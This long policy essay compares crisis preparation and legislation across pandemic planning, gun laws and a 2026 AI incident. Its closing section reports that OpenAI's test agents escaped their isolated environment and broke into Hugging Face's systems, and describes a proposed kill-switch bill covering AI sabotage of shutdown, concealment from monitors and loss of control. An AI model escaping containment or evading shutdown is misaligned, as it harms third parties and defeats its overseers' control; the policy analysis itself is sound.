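Hallett's best-known finding is that the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic. It prepared for influenza and got a coronavirus. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the Inquiry that the more serious mistake was aiming to deal with a disaster instead of preventing one. He had a motive to blame the strategy because he had inherited it, although he had also been responsible for it for 18 months. Still, he seems to be right. If influenza had threatened to kill 800,000 people, ministers would have come under the same pressure to stop it, and they would have had no better idea how.

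The assumption that the virus would spread anyway made some sense for influenza, which often passes from one person to the next within two or three days, too fast for contact tracers to keep up. It made less sense for coronaviruses, because in 2003 several countries had controlled SARS, a coronavirus disease, by tracing and isolating people, without a vaccine or a rapid test. A British public health agency recorded this in 2005.

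Britain had a programme for tracing and isolating people with diseases such as Ebola, but it was meant for a handful of patients. Its new treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Nobody had planned for a disease that required tracing and isolation on the scale of an influenza pandemic, and Hallett received no adequate explanation for this.

### Exercises Cygnus and Alice

In October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The exercise started in the seventh week of the imaginary outbreak, so nobody practised stopping the disease early. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons, many of them about hospitals, care homes and the handling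 of the dead.

Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. They agreed that officials should look at more radical ways to limit transmission, and they set up a board to improve readiness. The board's work plan left out the radical measures. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, during the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Hallett doubts that Brexit was the main reason for the delay, because the board was already going to miss its 2018 deadline.

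In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise that came closer to what happened with COVID-19. It dealt with an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Officials asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, and discussed quarantine and the use of hotels for isolation. Their list of 12 actions included writing a briefing paper on South Korea and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health did not assign the actions to anyone, and nobody completed either of these two.

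When COVID-19 arrived, the government effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy. On 12 March 2020 it stopped testing people with mild symptoms in the community, and on 23 March it ordered people to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the Inquiry that lockdown was an "ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which people could not go to work.

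In its second report, published in November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry defended the decision to lock down but blamed earlier delays for leaving ministers in that position (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). It found that the slow response could have caused more than 20,000 deaths (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). Some of the delay was due to poor judgement, which no plan could have prevented. But ministers who hesitated over a lockdown had few alternatives, because the country could not test or trace people in large numbers.

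### The bill that became the Coronavirus Act

The readiness board did finish a draft emergency law for an influenza pandemic. In *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Office paper of 9 March, Hammond and Sweeney (2020) told ministers that this draft had "formed the basis" of the new coronavirus bill. Another government paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that the two diseases differ medically but the legal needs were "not fundamentally distinct". Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in four sitting days, and it became law on 25 March (Institute for Government, *Coronavirus Act 2020*).

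The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) is dated 21 January 2020, before Britain had a confirmed case. Its 22 clauses and seven schedules would let retired nurses return to work, relax the rules on detaining mentally ill patients and on council care assessments, insure health workers against negligence claims, and simplify death registration and cremation paperwork. The drafters followed the strategy's assumption, and nearly all of these measures were for coping with absent staff and a large number of bodies. Only the power to close schools and nurseries was plainly useful for slowing the disease.

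The finished act was far larger, with 102 sections and 29 schedules. The *Coronavirus Bill Explanatory Notes* (2020) have headings that do not appear in the January draft, including powers over infectious people, gatherings and ports, sick pay, and postponing elections. Officials took the clause on food supply from their preparations for a no-deal Brexit, so the act drew on two contingency plans.

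This is good evidence that prepared text shapes emergency law, since dated documents and the officials responsible both confirm the link. It's weaker evidence that the text changed the course of the pandemic. Officials wrote many of the added clauses in about two months, so they could probably have written the prepared ones too, though this would have taken time they badly needed for other work. England's lockdown did not depend on the new act, because ministers imposed it through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Scotland and Northern Ireland did need the new act for their lockdowns, but the part they needed was one of the late additions.

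The lawyers Moosavian, Walker and Blick argue in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* that Britain panicked instead of using the carefully designed emergency laws it already had. They mainly mean the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations. The Law Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation* points out that Parliament wrote that law with pandemics in mind. Regulations under it lapse after 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within a week. By contrast, Sinclair notes in an article for the Legal Action Group that the coronavirus bill at first gave ministers its powers for two years. Sinclair adds that a parliamentary committee found some of these powers, such as postponing elections, had no stated link to any health emergency.

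The criticism of the haste is fair, because the government could have used the 2004 law for the first few weeks and given Parliament that time to read the bill. Relying on that law for longer would have been awkward, since pension rules and professional registers would have had to be remade every 30 days. Officials had also asked every department to confirm that its clauses needed an act of Parliament. MPs did secure a vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers.

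### The American playbook

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote a 69-page playbook for the early response to dangerous new diseases, including those caused by coronaviruses. For each stage of an outbreak, it listed the questions officials should ask, the agencies that should answer them and the decisions the White House would face. For example, officials were to check early whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and to consider opening the national stockpile if they did not.

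The Obama administration left its successor the playbook and, in January 2017, ran a pandemic exercise for incoming officials. By early 2020, about two-thirds of those who attended had left the government. President Trump's administration never adopted the playbook as policy, and when *Politico* published it in March 2020, an official replied that newer strategies had superseded it. The White House had also merged its pandemic office into a larger one in 2018. Officials called this streamlining, but critics said it left no senior person at the White House whose main job was to prepare for a pandemic.

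Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services tested the newer strategies in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, with 19 federal bodies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and it killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October warned that federal agencies did not agree on who was in charge, that the health department lacked the money and clear authority to lead, and that the country could not make enough masks and ventilators. Participants were also unsure how to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private manufacturers.

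The US health secretary led the response until late February 2020, when the vice-president took over. The Federal Emergency Management Agency became the lead agency in March. Trump did not invoke the Defense Production Act until 18 March. The national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, while the health department thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The government had handed out most of its masks in 2009 and never replaced them.

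The exercise came too late for anyone to fix much, but the shortage of masks had lasted ten years. Keeping the stockpile full costs money every year and earns nobody any credit, and much of its budget went on anthrax vaccine. Nobody was required to use the playbook, which contained no trigger for action, no funding and no binding orders to agencies. It also could not make leaders willing to act. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, and for weeks afterwards he assured the public that it was under control. If officials had followed the playbook, they might have ordered masks several weeks earlier, but the people who neglected it were also neglecting many other warnings.

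### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller returned to South Korea with MERS and visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, and about 17,000 people went into quarantine. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the hospitals where patients were catching the disease. At first only government laboratories could test for MERS.

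The public was furious, and reforms began that summer. The National Assembly let investigators obtain patients' phone locations and card payments, and required the government to publish where infected people had been. The government gave the head of its disease control agency the rank of vice-minister, opened an emergency operations centre staffed around the clock, and recruited more investigators. Hospitals added isolation rooms. In 2016 the government created an emergency approval process for diagnostic tests. During an outbreak, the disease agency could request a test, and the drug regulator could then let a company supply one without the usual long review.

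On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists worked through a scenario in which a family caught an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China. The choice of scenario was partly luck, but it meant the disease agency had just considered how to identify and test for a new virus when one appeared. On 27 January, a week after the first case, officials called more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station, asked them for a test and promised quick approval. They approved the first test eight days later. Private laboratories and hospitals started testing on 7 February, 18 days after the first case, and by the end of the month the country could test more than 10,000 people a day.

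The United States confirmed its first case on the same day as South Korea.

| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First emergency approval of a test | 4 February, for a company's test | 4 February, for the government's own test |
| Laboratories outside government can use other tests | 7 February | 29 February |
| Tests by mid-March | about 290,000 | about 60,000 |

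The United States had allowed emergency approvals since 2004, but this legal power hindered testing for COVID-19. Hospital laboratories could normally use tests they had developed themselves, but once the health secretary had declared an emergency, they needed the FDA's permission first. Most state laboratories could not get the test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to work because it had a faulty component, yet the FDA did not relax its rule until 29 February. South Korean officials used much the same power to bring companies into the testing effort.

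Britain also chose to rely on public laboratories. According to Hallett, its public health agency had acknowledged in 2017 that laboratories might run short of capacity in an outbreak, but thought it would probably not use private ones. It had planned to test for surveillance and research, not to test the general population.

The travel histories that South Korea published let strangers work out who some patients were, and the authorities later had to cut back the detail. In Daegu, the city with the largest early outbreak, some people died at home while waiting for a hospital bed. The reforms after MERS did not create South Korea's strong diagnostics industry, but it's hard to see how the companies could have legally supplied tests in early February without the emergency approval.

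South Korea's reforms are an example of a policy window. The country prepared because it had publicly failed to handle an outbreak that was frightening but small. British officials studied the same outbreak nine months later and asked the right questions, but 38 deaths in another country gave no minister a reason to insist on answers.

### Vaccines

The US government handled testing badly, but it had prepared very well for vaccines. Coronaviruses use a spike protein to enter human cells, and the protein changes shape in the process. Antibodies work best against the original shape, which is unstable. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities worked on this problem for years, partly by studying the coronavirus that causes MERS. By 2017 they had shown that two small changes to the protein would keep it in its original shape.

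Moderna's manufacturing method suited this discovery. Its vaccines contain messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. To target another virus, the company changes the instructions and keeps nearly everything else the same. Moderna and the NIH had been developing a MERS vaccine, and were planning to test how fast they could work by making one for Nipah, an unrelated virus.

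The genome of the new virus, sequenced by Chinese scientists, became public on 10 January 2020. Moderna and the NIH settled their vaccine design three days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 66 days after the genome's release. A team at Oxford University had its own reusable method, which uses a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry a gene from the target virus. The team had already tested a MERS vaccine made this way in people, and it started its COVID-19 trial on 23 April. In December Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech.

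Planning was only part of the reason for this success. No regulator had licensed a messenger RNA vaccine before, and the same approach might have failed against a virus like HIV, for which there is still no effective vaccine. Governments also spent billions of dollars on factories and doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. But the earlier years of research saved time that governments could not have made up in 2020, however much they spent.

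### What made preparation useful

Law was decisive mainly where it removed a specific obstacle, as South Korea's emergency approval did. Britain could impose a lockdown within days under a 1984 law, and the United States had the Defense Production Act and emergency approvals, but officials in both countries were slow to use their powers or used them badly.

Rehearsal did not distinguish the countries that did well from those that did badly very well either. Britain and the United States had held some of the largest exercises anywhere, and both exercises found real problems, but the people who wrote the reports could not spend money or give orders to fix them. Hallett concludes that the exercises had become an end in themselves. She recommends a national exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months and an action plan within six, so that outsiders can see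 what the government has left undone.

Staff and equipment were probably the most important difference. South Korea had companies that could make tests and laboratories that could run them. The NIH had a team that already worked on coronaviruses. Britain had few beds and a small tracing service, and neither could expand quickly. The existing institutions that Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to rely on in a crisis also need to be able to expand. The CDC was probably the most admired public health agency in the world, but in February 2020 a single faulty component in its test kit held up testing across the United States.

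The preparations that worked also tended to suit more than one disease. South Korea created its emergency approval with MERS in mind and used it for COVID-19, and the vaccine methods were designed to be adaptable. Christopher Wormald, the top civil servant at the British health department, told the Inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period". He now prefers flexible capabilities that officials can combine to suit each disease. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for AI. The UK government says it has since changed its crisis structures, and it published a general plan for national resilience in July 2025.

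This advice has two problems. First, capabilities are expensive, because a laboratory that can process 100,000 samples a day has little to do in a normal year. Hallett answers that the pandemic cost the British government more than £376 billion, which makes almost any laboratory look cheap. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody knew in 2015 which disaster to insure against, but even a small reduction in that sum would pay for a great deal of testing. Second, ministers also need to know when to use their capabilities. That still requires a plan, though a different one from the 2011 strategy. Somebody has to work out beforehand, at least roughly, how deadly a disease must be to justify closing schools or borders, and what those measures would cost.

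### Clarke's fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999) the American sociologist Lee Clarke argued that many disaster plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for events they have never experienced and could not control, and the plans serve mainly to persuade the public, regulators and often the planners that someone is in charge. Oil companies in Alaska planned to recover much of the oil from a huge tanker spill, which nobody had ever done, and the Exxon Valdez disaster in 1989 showed that the companies could not do it either. American civil defence officials planned to evacuate cities before a nuclear war as if this were a larger hurricane evacuation. Clarke did not think planners were usually lying, but he worried that a comforting plan leads people to accept a danger they would otherwise try to reduce.

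Much of the British record fits this description. Hancock told the Inquiry that when he learned about Exercise Cygnus, he was reassured that a board was dealing with the results. That board did not meet for most of his first 18 months as health secretary. The high rankings in the Global Health Security Index probably gave similar reassurance.

Clarke did think, however, that plans could be realistic where an organisation had relevant experience to draw on. South Korea had such experience from MERS, and the vaccine researchers were doing their usual work in 2020.

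The usual reply to critics like Clarke is that writing a plan matters more than the document, because people from different organisations meet, find out what the others can do, and know whom to call later. The best British evidence comes from Brexit. Ministers told the Inquiry that planning for a no-deal exit had given the government about 15,000 extra staff, larger stocks of medicines and a better understanding of supply chains, all of which it could use in 2020. One of them said it had made the country "match fit". Ministers who had diverted people from pandemic work had an obvious reason to say so, but the staff and the medicines were real, and these benefits did not depend much on the Brexit plans being accurate.

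Only people who take part in an exercise benefit from it, though. Just eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships joined Exercise Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not obtain the report until 2020, after another organisation went to court over it. The association did not learn about Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said councils would have changed their local plans if they had known quarantine might matter.

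## Gun laws after mass shootings in Australia and the United States

Australia's state governments, unlike Britain's councils, had seen the proposals before the crisis. Some had been rejecting plans for national gun laws for almost a decade. On 28 April 1996 a man with two military-style semi-automatic rifles, which reload themselves after each shot, killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. Twelve days later all nine Australian governments (federal, state and territory) agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and to register every gun.

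Australia's states and territories make their own gun laws, and the federal government controls little besides imports. John Howard, who had been prime minister for less than two months, therefore had to persuade, pay or threaten eight other governments.

### Nine years of refusals

In December 1987, after two massacres in Melbourne, Prime Minister Bob Hawke called a national summit on guns. It failed, mainly because Tasmania and Queensland objected. Chapman (1998), in *The campaign for gun control*, recounts that the premier of New South Wales walked out and predicted that reform would take a massacre in Tasmania. (Simon Chapman, a public health researcher, was a leading campaigner for the new laws, so he is hardly neutral.)

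The police ministers of the states and territories had guns on the agenda at 20 of their 29 meetings. In May 1995 they agreed on a national code for licensing, mail-order sales, safety training and storage. However, Darby and Ryle (1995) reported in *States agree on gun control code* that the ministers had not resolved the argument over registering all guns.

In a 1991 poll, about nine in ten people in Sydney and Melbourne wanted to ban semi-automatic guns, but politicians were more influenced by what had happened in New South Wales. A Labor government there had tightened the gun laws and then lost the 1988 election badly. The next government scrapped the law, and Labor concluded that it had lost because of guns. One analyst calculated that the issue could have affected at most five of the 20 seats Labor lost, but the party avoided the subject for eight years.

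In 1991, Tasmania's parliament had also given the police minister the power to ban rapid-fire centre-fire weapons, the more powerful kind, but no minister used it until a week after Port Arthur.

### Old terms and new ones

Howard ordered an emergency meeting of police ministers the day after the killings. According to the *Introduction* to Chapman's book, the attorney-general and a federal law enforcement board drafted the reforms from the recommendations of an inquiry held after the Melbourne massacres. The inquiry's report, the National Committee on Violence's *Violence Directions for Australia* (1990), had called for uniform national gun laws. The eleven resolutions in the Australasian Police Ministers' Council's *Special Firearms Meeting* (1996) follow that report closely in some places and go beyond it in others.

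| | National Committee on Violence, 1990 | Police ministers, 10 May 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic rifles and shotguns | Only for people with a specific need | Banned, except for official use and some farmers and professional shooters |
| Pump-action shotguns | No separate recommendation | Banned on similar terms |
| Registration | All guns, in a national computer registry | All guns, in linked state registries |
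| Waiting period for a licence | 28 days | 28 days, and again for each gun bought |
| Private sales | Only through licensed dealers | Only through licensed dealers |
| Self-defence as a reason to own a gun | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Unlawful guns | Permanent amnesty | 12-month amnesty, with compensation for banned guns |

The shared details and Chapman's testimony make it fairly clear that the 1990 report shaped the agreement. *Australian Gun Laws* (Alpers, 2017) says that the wording contained "no major surprise" and that the stunning news was that every government had accepted it. But the officials could have found much the same terms elsewhere. The New South Wales law of the late 1980s had been very similar, and early in 1996 a member of that state's parliament was planning a comprehensive gun bill. Campaigners had no hope of passing it, but wanted a model text ready for when the politics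 changed. The report probably saved the drafters some time, and after years of argument every minister at the meeting already knew the main objections.

The most important new term was compensation. According to Chapman's *The main reforms*, the buyback was apparently the first anywhere to require owners to surrender certain guns and pay them full market value. The federal government paid for it by raising the income levy that funds public health insurance, which made it harder for the states to object to the cost. Owners handed in 643,726 banned guns, according to Rath and Griffith's *Firearms Regulation* (1999), and received more than A$300 million.

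The ban on pump-action shotguns was also a late addition. Howard said at his press conference after the meeting that the federal proposal had not included them (Howard, 1996, *Transcript of the Prime Minister the Hon John Howard MP Press Conference*). In return, farmers who could convince the police that no other gun would meet their needs were allowed a low-powered semi-automatic.

### How Howard got eight governments to agree

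By 29 April, all three main parties in Tasmania had agreed to support a ban on military-style semi-automatics and the registration of all guns. The Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia, which opposed the new laws, reports this in *How Howard fast-tracked the NFA*, based on cabinet papers. Tasmania had been one of the two states most resistant to tighter gun laws, so its change of position left Queensland more isolated.

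Howard could also threaten a referendum to transfer power over guns from the states to the federal government, an option he later called "nuclear". He was confident of winning it, and the polls suggest he was right. In early May, 90 percent of Australians supported a ban on automatic and semi-automatic guns, and 95 percent supported a register. The Australian's *Howard Call for Guns Crackdown* (1996) reported that New South Wales was already prepared to give up its power over guns.

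Howard's own party probably mattered most. He was a conservative who governed in coalition with the National Party, which represented many rural gun owners. Labor had long been more sympathetic to gun control, so it was unlikely to oppose him. Before 1996, if either major party proposed stricter laws, gun owners could threaten to vote for the other. Then, for a few months, they had no major party to turn to.

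Pressure to weaken the agreement began almost at once. Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory wanted owners to be able to keep their semi-automatics if a gunsmith "crimped" the magazine so that it held only two rounds. Military experts advised that owners could undo the change. Howard refused to allow crimping, and the states gave way at a second meeting in July. If the first meeting had taken place in July, as originally planned, the governments might well have agreed to much less.

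The shooters' association blames several mistakes on the speed of the negotiations and the failure to consult gun owners. The resolutions required licence holders to be 18 and did not mention teenagers who shot under supervision. They also recognised only target sports that featured in events such as the Olympics, which excluded many practised by Australian clubs. The second mistake does look like the result of haste. But the 1990 report had also set a minimum age of 18 without mentioning supervised teenagers, so the first mistake may be a gap that the drafters copied after nobody had noticed it for six years.

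Every state and territory changed its laws substantially, but Rath and Griffith found in 1999 that none had fully complied with the agreement. In late 2023, governments were still agreeing to build a single national register.

### Sandy Hook and the vote of April 2013

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. President Obama, who had just won re-election, made stricter gun laws a priority.

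Supporters of gun control had a proposal ready. Since the 1990s, federal law had required licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to check whether a buyer had a disqualifying record, such as a serious criminal conviction. In 1999, after the Columbine school shooting, the Senate had narrowly voted to extend the checks to private sales at gun shows, but the measure never became law. In 2011, Senator Charles Schumer had introduced a bill for nearly universal checks. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, who both had good ratings from the National Rifle Association, then wrote a milder version. It covered sales at gun shows and through advertisements, exempted transfers between relatives and friends, and prohibited a national gun registry.

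On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for their amendment, which failed because it needed 60 votes. In polls, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all buyers, close to the support Howard had for his ban. Even with 60 votes in the Senate, the bill would have gone to a Republican-majority House that was unlikely to pass it.

One reasonable objection to the proposal was that background checks on private sales would not have stopped the Sandy Hook gunman, who used weapons his mother had bought legally. A ban on semi-automatic rifles addressed the shooting more directly, but it won only 40 votes that day. Congress had banned the manufacture of many such weapons in 1994, but the law had a sunset clause, and Congress let the ban expire ten years later.

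Opponents of gun control had proposals ready as well. On the same afternoon, 57 senators voted for an amendment that would have made states recognise one another's permits to carry a concealed gun. It won three more votes than the background check proposal but failed under the same 60-vote rule. If a simple majority had been enough, the Senate would have passed both after Sandy Hook, tightening the law on background checks and loosening it on concealed guns.

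### The narrower law of 2022

On 24 May 2022 an 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a racist gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo. President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act on 25 June. It was the most significant federal gun law in almost three decades, though much weaker than the bill the Senate considered in 2013.

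The Act gave officials up to ten business days to examine the juvenile and mental health records of gun buyers under 21. It barred more people convicted of violence against a dating partner from owning guns, made it a specific federal crime to buy a gun for someone who could not legally have one, and paid for mental health care and school safety. It also funded state crisis programmes, including "red flag" laws, which let a court temporarily take guns from a dangerous person. It did not require background checks on all private sales.

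The Senate passed the bill 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favor. Some of its provisions had been proposed before, such as the rule on dating partners, a version of which Congress had dropped from another bill that March. The longer check on young buyers fit the recent shootings because both gunmen were 18 and had bought their rifles legally.

The 60-vote rule was the same as in 2013, and the Senate was evenly divided between the parties. The negotiators succeeded mostly because they asked for less. John Cornyn, who led the talks for the Republicans, had proposed the amendment on concealed guns in 2013, and he refused to ban any type of weapon or raise the minimum age for buying one. The 60-vote rule doesn't always prevent a law from passing, but it gives the most reluctant senators whose votes are needed a great deal of control over what the law contains.

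### Plan, blockers or party

Both countries had prepared proposals, so having a plan cannot explain why Australia banned semi-automatic rifles and the United States couldn't extend background checks. The number of people or institutions able to block reform doesn't explain it very well either, since Howard needed the agreement of eight other governments, and the same eight had failed to agree in 1987. But each premier could normally deliver the votes of a disciplined party, and Howard could offer money or threaten a referendum. Obama had little to offer or threaten that would sway a senator who was more worried about losing a primary. He couldn't bypass the Senate, and a ban like Australia's would also have had to survive a challenge under the constitutional right to bear arms.

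The alignment of the parties seems to explain more, although it is hard to separate from the other differences. Australia's main parties briefly agreed. In the United States, gun control had already divided the parties, and a shooting did not give both sides the same reason to act. Rules for AI might yet divide parties in the same way. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, Frey and Kirk compared answers to a long-running national survey from 1987 to 2018. They found that mass shootings raised support for stricter gun permits among Democrats but not among other Americans. School shootings did raise support in both parties, but the bill still failed after the school shooting at Sandy Hook.

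Chapman argues that a massacre was necessary for reform in Australia, but that years of advocacy had prepared the public to see gun control as the obvious response. He disagrees with commentators who thought the number of deaths at Port Arthur had made reform inevitable, because many disasters kill more people and change little. His explanation based on advocacy looks incomplete after Sandy Hook, since American advocates had done similar work and had public support.

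### Opposite laws from the same kind of event

The American states offer a better test than a comparison of two countries, which differ in too many ways to sort out. The states share a federal constitution and have had many mass shootings under legislatures of both parties. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examined more than 20,000 gun bills from all 50 states between 1989 and 2014, over 3,000 of which became law. It compared gun legislation in states in the year after a mass shooting with legislation in states that had not had one, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

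A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15 percent over the following year, or two to three bills on top of the roughly 16 that the average state considered annually. In slides on the study, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra count 940 deaths from public mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, about 0.1 percent of all firearm deaths, while ordinary homicides accounted for almost 40 percent. Legislators evidently responded to the sudden public event, as Birkland would expect, and much less to everyday gun deaths.

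Which bills became law depended on who controlled the legislature. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain because an earlier draft of the study put it at 75 percent. The study found no significant effect on the laws passed in states with Democratic legislatures, nor on the number of laws that tightened restrictions.

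The last result is consistent with some states tightening their gun laws after a mass shooting, as Connecticut, New York and Colorado did within months of Sandy Hook. The study counts laws without weighing their importance, so a legislature that passes one sweeping act would look less active than one that passes three small ones. It may also miss part of the effect of the most famous shootings, because they can change laws in the comparison states too. But the finding about Republican legislatures is hard to reconcile with the idea that a crisis pushes governments towards one obvious remedy.

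In November 2017 a gunman killed about two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, and a neighbour with a rifle shot and wounded him. Supporters of gun rights concluded that more worshippers should be armed. In 2019 the state's Republican legislature clarified that people with a licence could carry guns in places of worship unless the owners forbade it. Supporters of gun control drew the opposite lesson from the shooting, because the gunman's conviction for domestic violence should have stopped him from buying a gun, but the Air Force had failed to report it.

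This weakens Friedman's claim more than the earlier cases do. After a shooting, "the ideas that are lying around" include two contradictory sets of bills. Both sides have a text ready, so readiness can't explain which set passes. Preparation may still decide which restriction a Democratic legislature passes, or which exemption a Republican one does. It can also help campaigners organise. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter laws to be better informed and readier with specific policies after future shootings than earlier campaigners had been. The same article reports that more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

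Party control doesn't always decide the outcome, either. In February 2018 a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Within a month the state's Republican legislature and governor raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 and passed a red flag law, both of which the National Rifle Association opposed. The same act also funded training and arming some school staff.

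## The US response to the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its models were responsible. Two days later, House members from both parties introduced two bills that would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Florida had passed a law within a month of the Parkland shooting, but Congress had passed neither bill by the start of December. The most prominent national measure at that point was a voluntary accord that companies could break without penalty.

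### The attack and its disclosure

An AI agent is a system that can carry out tasks, such as running code or making payments, with little human supervision. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company where developers store and share AI models and data. Anadolu reports that they were pursuing a narrow test objective. According to Financial Express, Hugging Face hosts a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for this kind of hacking, which probably made it a target.

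The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and said that the intruder was probably an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reviews. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

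The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had trouble investigating because the safeguards that stop leading American models from helping hackers can also block defenders. It used an openly available Chinese model instead.

The break-in had been over for a week when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, so federal officials had no emergency to manage. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed and was monitoring the situation. For the government, the attack was more a focusing event than a crisis. It was also a fairly clear warning shot, since the agents had acted against their operators' intentions and done limited damage.

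### Proposals that were older than the disclosure

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, presented their AI Kill Switch Act partly as a response to the Hugging Face attack. But the text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI came forward.

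The Kill Switch Act fits another event, which its sponsors already had in mind, much better than it fits the attack. Their press release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu complained elsewhere that Washington had improvised with a trade law not designed for AI emergencies, and that it had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown "felt around the world". So officials had used an existing law from another field because they had nothing more suitable.

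The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took it from a much longer discussion draft dated 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

Other measures predated OpenAI's disclosure. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had just proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. In June, Moran had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, and Trump had signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. Illinois already had a law on the safety of frontier models, SB 315, which Trahan's office listed on 21 July among the state laws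 that the FRONTIER Act would displace.

Warner called the attack "precisely why we need secure testing with government agencies engaged". The attack supports his general point about visibility, but any scheme that begins shortly before release would miss earlier incidents like this one. OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own testing, and the company had not yet released one of the two models.

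### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The Act would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The system would be covered only if the company also offered it to outside customers and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

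Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The Act recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
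- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the Act defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires that someone be harmed. The Act's examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

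Once an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action proportionate to the danger, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The mildest steps would slow the system down, give it less computing power or disable a single capability. The company could also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. A full shutdown would be the last resort, because hospitals or power companies might depend on the model by then.

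A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

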